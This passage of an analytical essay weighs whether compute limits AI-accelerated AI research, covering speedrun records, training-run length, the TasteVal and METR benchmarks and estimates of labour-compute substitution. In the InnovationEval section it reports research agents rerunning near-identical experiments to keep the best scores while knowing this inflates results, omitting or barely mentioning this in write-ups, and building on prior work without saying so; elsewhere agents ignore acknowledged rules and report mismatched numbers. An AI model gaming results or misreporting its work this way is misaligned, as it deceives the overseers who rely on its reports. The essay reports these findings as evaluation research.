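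A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year, far above the 1.5 that Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale work implies. Much of the difference comes from contestants adopting existing techniques. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library. In one analysis of the records, techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for a factor of 3, and new inventions for only 1.6. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach separately estimated the saving in arithmetic operations since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 at roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

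The contest's best-known invention is Muon, which came from the third record. Muon is an *optimizer*, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. It adjusts the update to each block of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate it. Contestants tested Muon for a few dollars, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese models thousands of times larger than the contest's.

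One success doesn't establish how often this happens. The public record contains only ideas that made the small model faster, so it leaves out any that would help only a large one. Nobody has systematically tested the other 76 recorded ideas at full size, and some probably wouldn't transfer because they exploit features of a run that lasts under two minutes.

### Waiting for the final run

Even with good small tests, the developer still has to train the large model, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

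Training runs are unlikely to lengthen forever, because a developer can wait and start later with better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The longest training run* that runs started later would overtake any run longer than 14 or 15 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the limit is about nine months, which leading developers would reach around 2027 on current trends.

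A short calculation gives the same answer. Suppose a developer must finish by a certain date and fixes its hardware and algorithms at the start of a run of length *T*. If the combined efficiency of hardware and algorithms grows at a continuous rate *g*, then starting *T* earlier makes each day of training worth e^(−*gT*) as much, and the total is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

The best length for a training run is *T* = 1/*g*, where *g* is the combined exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

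By the same formula, if AI sped up research so that algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best run length would fall to about 4.6 months. At thirtyfold a year, it would be a little over 3 months. Developers therefore have some choice over the delay of a final run, and faster progress gives them a reason to shorten it. Amdahl's law would overstate the obstacle because it treats the waiting share as fixed. However, a shorter run uses less compute unless the developer adds chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

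Developers already shorten runs in several ways. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, and suggests that commercial pressure made OpenAI unwilling to spend longer. Including experiments, OpenAI's total spending on development was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Developers can also split work across chips. The Olmo team ran its 100-billion-token second stage twice in parallel, on 512 chips each, and merged the two models. The stage took about a day and a half.

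Another approach is to keep improving an existing model. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, for another 21 days on 224 chips. This produced a stronger model, Olmo 3.1, for about $226,000, roughly 8% of the cost of the original run. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training and more efficient training can substitute for new pretraining runs.

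Post-training also involves delays. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated the model's attempts and another updated the model. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as learning from it, so the second group was idle roughly 75% of the time, and a faster update step would have barely shortened the run. Ettinger and colleagues report that engineering work on the whole process made this stage four times as fast. The final reinforcement-learning runs still lost at least a day out of five to unstable machines, and AI systems that find and fix faults quickly could recover some of that time.

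### A six-week delay

A developer that postpones the final pretraining run of its next model by six weeks, for example, may lose much less than six weeks if it continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

If algorithms improve 3 times a year and the company's chips grow as fast as the world's stock, a run that starts six weeks later does about 30% more useful training each day. A 90-day run would take about 69 days, making up half of the delay. Work during the wait, such as experiments on the chips that pretraining would have used and further post-training of existing models, could recover some of the rest.

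How much the delay slows the company depends on whether pretraining limits its progress. If the next important advance needed the finished large model, perhaps because that model would do better research than its predecessor, the delay could set the company back by weeks. The setback would also be larger if small experiments were a poor guide to large runs, because six weeks of small-scale research would then do less to improve the run that follows.

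## What AI agents achieve with a fixed experiment budget

A company that cannot get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has if its researchers choose better experiments. To measure how much more, an evaluator can give people and AI systems the same problem and the same amount of chip time, then compare their results. If one researcher gets as far in 20 chip-hours as another does in 40, the better choices have the same effect as doubling the chip's speed.

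Gains of this kind also raise the CES ceiling on research effort, which is proportional to the number of experiments. Learning twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as running twice as many, so it doubles the ceiling.

### How TasteVal measures research taste

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research use this method to measure research taste. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, including choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning existing models and making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but they published one task that is not part of the benchmark.

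In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small model. The raw text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but the score is the model's average loss over all nine languages, and Zulu counts as much as Chinese. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the model would have to train on all the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out by experiment whether that much repetition improves the score more than using some of those tokens for other languages.

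Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The researcher describes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. This way, the researcher's coding skill doesn't affect the score. The researcher sees a validation score after each submission, but the final result is based on a hidden test score.

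Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task. The experts had the same chip budget and coding agent as the models, and no AI help in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

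The *compute multiplier* compares how many hours the model and that baseline take to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and the model passes 1.0 after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so being four times better on one task cancels being four times worse on another.

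This comparison fails for very weak models because every model that finishes below the expert's first result would get the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0 is closest to it in release date. They convert the results to expert units using models they can compare with two of these three baselines.

### Results by model

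Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately crude solution and 1 is the best expert's score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
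| **Best expert on each task** | **1.00** | | **1.00** |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.60 |
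| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.19 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.02–0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the best experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since.

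Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of a recent acceleration. Both trends are possible because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on. Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half the compute to match the best expert, but after the full 40 hours it was only 14% ahead. Doubling the effective compute on these tasks therefore produces a modestly better model.

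An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour. Chip time accounts for at most $100 of each figure.

### Paying for thought instead of chip time

TasteVal does not count thinking against the compute budget, so it can also measure how much more a model achieves with the same chips when it thinks longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, the model was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its highest ordinary setting, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain. It also read more widely, wrote down predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping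 a bad run.

The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%, or very roughly $140 a run. A researcher who is 1.38 times as efficient needs about 11 fewer chip-hours to match a 40-hour result. At $2.50 an hour, that saves only about $28, so renting more chip time would be cheaper than thinking harder. If the same thinking could save the same fraction of a 40-hour experiment on a hundred chips, it would save about $2,750. Heavy reasoning makes most sense before large runs, or when a company cannot buy more chips at any price.

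A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments and the earlier scores from the same runs, then asked them to predict the next score. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

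Models still handled noise worse than the strongest experts did. Those experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to abandon an idea halfway.

Neither the models nor the experts invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. It also found none among the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for any researcher, human or AI, to invent something new.

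### What the tasks leave out

Jaffe and Sherburn list several ways the results could mislead. Their tasks give quick, clean feedback, with scoring typically taking under ten minutes, and require no coordination with other researchers. Each task fits on one chip, far below the scale of work at a leading laboratory. The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the part of research taste involved in choosing what to work on. If progress so far has come from better tuning and recombining existing ideas, it may slow once further gains need new ones.

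Other biases run the opposite way. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimise the software around the models, and they gave the agents far less money than the experts cost. Laboratories may not yet train their models specifically for taste. The benchmark also measures serial compute, where experiments run one after another on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn expect taste to improve faster when researchers can run experiments in parallel.

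An experiment on four tasks tested the effect of clean feedback by hiding the scoring rule and the validation set. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests, but those built by Opus 4.5 often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is unfair to the models because the experts had clean feedback.

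In another benchmark, agents must devise their own measures of progress throughout. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a November test by the startup Synthetic Sciences, which gave five models 12 hours with H100 chips on each of 25 open research problems. None reached the top performance level on any problem. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 0.523 on a normalised scale.

Forecasts depend heavily on how representative TasteVal is. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's help to researchers was growing too slowly to sustain an acceleration, but they left research taste for later work. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 15% more effective experimental compute per point. When Jaffe and Sherburn add this growth to the condition for a self-sustaining feedback loop, the loop sustains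 itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. That result assumes that AI directs every experiment and laboratories spend no research money on people. If a third of the spending goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

### The expenditure horizon

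Agents and people divide their budgets very differently between thinking and experiments, so METR proposed in July 2026 to compare them by total money spent. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a group of people would improve something by the same amount. The agent gives better value below that budget, and people do above it.

METR tried the measure on the nanoGPT speedrun. It calculated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make the training run 1% faster, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let agents continue from a record of about 86 seconds, with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each, and tested their best solutions repeatedly to remove lucky results.

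Opus 4.8 made the run about 1.5% faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, people would deliver a 1.3% gain for that sum, about the same as the agent, and a 4% gain for the full $10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR re-tested them.

The agents' gains levelled off early. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further runs add little once it has found those. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient set-up would cut this cost without much increasing the total gain. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but thought most just adjusted settings and would help little with other models. The two human contributors had each spent only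 about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck.

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The measure also stops working once an agent outperforms people at every budget. On four TasteVal tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted score against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the experts at lower cost, so their scores never matched.

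### Inventing a training method

TasteVal and the speedrun give credit for any improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI, InnovationEval, which asks an agent to match a specific advance by human researchers. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times TasteVal's allowance, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

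Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain under a generous interpretation, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had already learned.

Both agents also used compute to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest scores, a practice that can make even a useless method seem to work. The agents' own records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A person would therefore have to check every result, which uses up some of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

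GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but both still fell short of the original result. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These agents had the right idea, so they must have gone wrong in carrying it out or in interpreting early results.

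InnovationEval has so far used only one human advance, chosen because it worked. Most human research projects would probably also fail to match that advance with 3,000 GPU-hours, so the 15% comes from comparing an ordinary attempt by an agent with a successful one by humans.

### A week of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the target score. In its *shadow evaluation*, an agent is given the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other sought a way to detect when the data reaching a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

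Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own reasoning and separate credit for GPUs. The authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including a literature search, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines, and people stepped in for only one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

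Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures in the agents' records:

- **Judgement.** The agents did not recognise how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They dismissed promising ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- **Creativity.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. One of the human authors noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".
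- **Backtracking.** Neither agent ever started again from scratch. The agent on the second paper had ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left before its original deadline.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents used less than half of their reasoning budget. The agent on the personas paper planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
- **Following instructions.** The agents ignored rules that they had acknowledged earlier, including the conference's page limit.

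The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a good automatic reviewer could help train better research agents. But they can't tell whether this reviewer was good, because none of the papers it reviewed deserved acceptance.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Some members of the core team are also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is close. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Models have improved since, and Opus 5.5's multiplier on TasteVal is almost three times that of Opus 4.8.

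### Short of judgement or short of compute

Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts on TasteVal but failed at both NeurIPS questions, partly because TasteVal supplied a precise question and a score after each attempt. TasteVal also required models to use their full budget, so an agent that would have quit early had to keep looking.

An agent that stops with most of its budget unspent would gain nothing from a larger one. Many shorter projects also seem to gain nothing from a larger budget. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three older agents write 117 computer science papers, none of which reached the standard of a leading conference. The researchers used a faster chip to rerun all the topics that needed a GPU and ruled out compute as the bottleneck. The main weakness was the experiments, which were often too small or missed parts of the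 plan. Some papers reported numbers that did not match the agents' own results. Newer models in Prime Intellect's optimizer-design contest also differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

In other cases, a larger budget would probably have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money comparing hypotheses before testing one at a larger scale, and its final experiments were again too small. It could have run larger ones with more money, or with a better plan for the same money.

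On TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often settled on their first workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. So a model with better judgement needs less compute to reach a given result, but it can also use more compute productively before its results stop improving. As agents improve, chips may become the limit for a laboratory that currently gains little from giving agents more of them.

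Tests on a single chip can't show when that will happen at the scale of a leading laboratory. OpenRSI, a research community with partners at several American universities, is preparing tasks that would give each agent about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours, or 145 to 520 times TasteVal's budget.

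## Estimates of how far labour can replace compute in AI research

TasteVal measures how much one researcher gets out of one chip. To estimate how far labour can replace compute across a whole company, economists have looked at what AI companies buy. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers over the past decade. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. If they kept roughly the same mix, each researcher presumably needs a fairly fixed amount of compute.

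### What four laboratories bought

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion*. A company that gets its research done as cheaply as possible will choose its inputs so that

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, compute per staff member rises by a factor of 2^σ, so σ is the slope of a line through the data on log scales.

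Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from the published accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. Their price of computing was the rent on the chips that each laboratory was probably using at the time. They had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

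The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. At that value, a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, and enough research labour could make up for any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, defined as research compute divided by training compute. They did this because tests on small models may become less informative as models get larger, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the latest model. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

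Both answers come from the fact that the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on computing, but they use different prices. The price of a given amount of arithmetic fell steeply, which suggests that the laboratories were using computing in place of other things, since they spent more on it as it got cheaper. The price of an experiment as large as the latest model rose faster than wages, which suggests that they can't do without computing, since they spent more on it even as it got more expensive.

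| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu report that these checks do not change the overall result. That is true of the right-hand column, but the left-hand column is less stable. Pricing compute differently lowers σ there to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to say whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

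### Problems with the data

The near-frontier version depends most on the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run never changes. Training compute is then on both sides of the regression, which leaves only headcount to explain. The result therefore depends on whether laboratories with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labour became more expensive relative to compute, and in the data they didn't. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

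It has probably changed. Epoch AI estimated, as described earlier, that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. One critic pointed out that the method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2023 and 2024 together, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. If the method undercounted research compute by the same proportion every year, σ would be unaffected, but an undercount that grew as computing got cheaper would distort it.

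The method also assumes that laboratories can hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage. If they can't, they may buy chips because talent is unavailable, and their spending would then be weak evidence of how well one replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu also note that the data cover four companies over a few years, that the headcounts include sales and operations staff, that the formula treats all researchers as identical, and that something else may have driven both wages and compute. They see an argument for each version. The compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

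### Do experiments have to grow with the model?

The choice between the two versions determines whether better algorithms can relieve a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and each experiment keeps needing the same amount of compute, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off such an explosion.

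But better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If they reduce the compute needed for AI researchers and for experiments by the same proportion, both inputs grow together, σ no longer matters, and progress accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. This doesn't hold if experiments have to match the latest model in size, because a company that can do more with each chip will also train a larger model, so the number of experiments it can run at that size stays the same.

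A company could avoid the problem by no longer enlarging its models. If its final training run used a thousandth of the compute it could otherwise use, it could run far more experiments close to that size. Algorithms that improve threefold each year would take a little over six years to make up for the smaller run. If the extra experiments made algorithms improve ten times as fast, this would take about eight months. The approach only works if the discoveries that matter can be made on the smaller model.

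Better researchers could also learn more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. They hold the multiplier constant, so it has no effect on their σ. An AI that was much better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would raise the multiplier, but we couldn't estimate by how much using data from 2014 to 2024.

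### A number borrowed from manufacturing

Before this study, the usual evidence was a σ of 0.7 for manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue for a low ceiling. The figure came from the economists Oberfield and Raval, and Epoch AI offered it only as an example because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. At that value, Epoch AI expected a software-driven acceleration to run short of compute and end before software became ten times as efficient. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later version of the manufacturing study with a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the ceiling on research speed to between two and about five times today's pace.

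Tom Davidson's reply for Forethought makes seven objections to using such numbers. The simplest is that estimates of σ are messy and hard to get right. That is true, but measurement error could have made the factory figure too high as easily as too low. Another is that the factory studies cover a narrow range of labour-to-capital ratios, while AI research has covered a much wider one. Compute in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have kept finding useful ways to use it. This is evidence that research can adapt to more compute per unit of labour, but automation would mean less.

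To show how much worker quality might matter, Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times as fast. If they are right, that change alone would reach the ceiling that a σ of 0.7 allows, before any AI became better than the best people. However, this estimate rests on only eight guesses about a hypothetical company.

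Davidson also considers an extreme case of the argument that σ rises over time as people adapt their methods. With unlimited AI workers, a laboratory could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that there is no absolute barrier to replacing compute entirely with labour, but the method is useless in practice because the workers run on chips and would need vastly more compute than running the experiment directly.

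He replies that the argument about near-frontier experiments proves too much. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so those chips can run fewer frontier-sized experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that support his premise. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year and the stock of chips by a factor of about 3.3, so the number of possible frontier-sized runs falls by roughly a quarter each year. Continued progress despite this decline is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, where fewer experiments would mean slower progress however many people were hired. It is compatible with a σ of 0.7, because staff numbers were also growing by a factor of two or three a year and could have made up for the lost experiments.

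Davidson's sixth objection is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up progress even tenfold, when they could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise all their software. Factories have few similar ways to save. But the objection rests on a judgement about the quantity in dispute, so it carries only as much weight as the judgement of people who know AI research.

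Finally, he suggests that AI could improve by several routes, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. Better prompting tools and better training data, for instance, may need few large experiments. Such routes clearly exist, but the gains from them can be limited. For example, a company that perfected the software around a model would still have the same model.

Davidson is unsure whether he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion. His odds of a software intelligence explosion, given earlier, are well above what the factory figures imply but below 50%.

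### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former staff of leading AI companies were asked to imagine an extreme case. In this scenario, a company has 900 times the cognitive labour, reached as in Davidson and Houlden's estimate, with 30 AI copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

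| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of the whole field | Gain from shrinking experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× at first, rising to 3× | 5% |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× | larger than from removing all bugs (1.5× to 2×) |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly far more | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× at first, falling to about 3× | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× at first, rising to between 5× and 10× | 15% to 20% |

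Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips, so more labour would not produce an enormous speedup. Another said that progress in fields such as robotics needs data from the physical world, and thought the best use of abundant thinking would be to build laboratories that produce this data faster. One worried that thousands of extra workers might mostly create work for each other.

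Their range of 2 to 20 covers nearly all of the economists' disagreement. With equal shares for labour and experiments, the CES formula gives a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour if σ is 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup if σ is about 0.93. The interviews are therefore consistent with either a tight ceiling on the speedup or almost no ceiling. They give only weak support to Davidson's view that factory estimates are too low, because three of the five interviewees put the early speedup at about threefold or less.

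Estimates vary most in the last column of the table, from a 5% gain to a tenfold one. Several researchers said that people already run many small experiments, and that these mainly take coding time, which automation would nearly eliminate. The benefit depends on which results also hold for larger models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which improves models the size of GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2. An AI doing research only on small models might never discover the technique.

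Researchers also disagreed about how much better experiment selection could get. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", partly because noise limits what anyone can learn from past results. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better selection could matter a lot.

The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and think their sample leans towards people who expect fast progress. The answers also predate capable research agents, and researchers who have since watched agents write and run experiments might give quite different numbers.

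### The company with one week

People find it hard to picture a laboratory with far more research labour than today's, so one thought experiment imagines a laboratory with far less. It compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
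| Their quality | median | mixed, as at leading companies | equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a real one whose AI staff think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 and their chips seem 50 times slower. Most people expect the slow company to achieve very little in its week, and the argument's proponents guess that the normal company would match it in a tenth of a year or less. They then ask why going from the normal company to the automated one should give a smaller speedup than going from the slow company to the normal one. They estimate a speedup of at least 10 times, with a best guess of 20.

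One objection to the details is that no one can complete a three-month training run in a week, however many chips they have, so the slow company fails partly for reasons unrelated to thinking. Proponents reply that one should imagine chips that are 50 times faster instead of 50 times more numerous. Another objection is that today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always had few people and enormous computing power would have automated its searches long ago, and would do much better than one suddenly put in that position.

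A deeper weakness of the argument is that the two steps are not symmetrical when the inputs are complements. In the CES formula with equal shares and a σ of 0.71, close to Epoch AI's figure, cutting labour fiftyfold makes research 14 times slower, but raising it fiftyfold makes research only 3.5 times faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on the speedup can therefore agree, without contradiction, that the slow company would be hopeless.

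Proponents answer that this requires humanity to be at a special point, where labour has just stopped being the scarce input. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than people could have run the same calculation and wrongly concluded that human speed would hardly help them. A sceptic can reply that the balance is no coincidence, because companies divide their money so that an extra dollar on chips is worth about as much as an extra dollar on staff. But in AI, no salary can buy an employee who thinks ten times as fast, which weakens this reply. If companies would buy far more talent than the market can supply, labour is scarcer than their spending suggests, and the automated company would gain more than 3.5-fold.

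### Counting experiments in the returns to research

A large initial speedup still fades if each improvement supplies less new effort than the next one needs. Eth and Davidson found that AI software has been improving at least about as fast as research effort has grown, which would put *r* around or above 1. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates were about 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty was wide, but the whole 90% range for language models was above 1.

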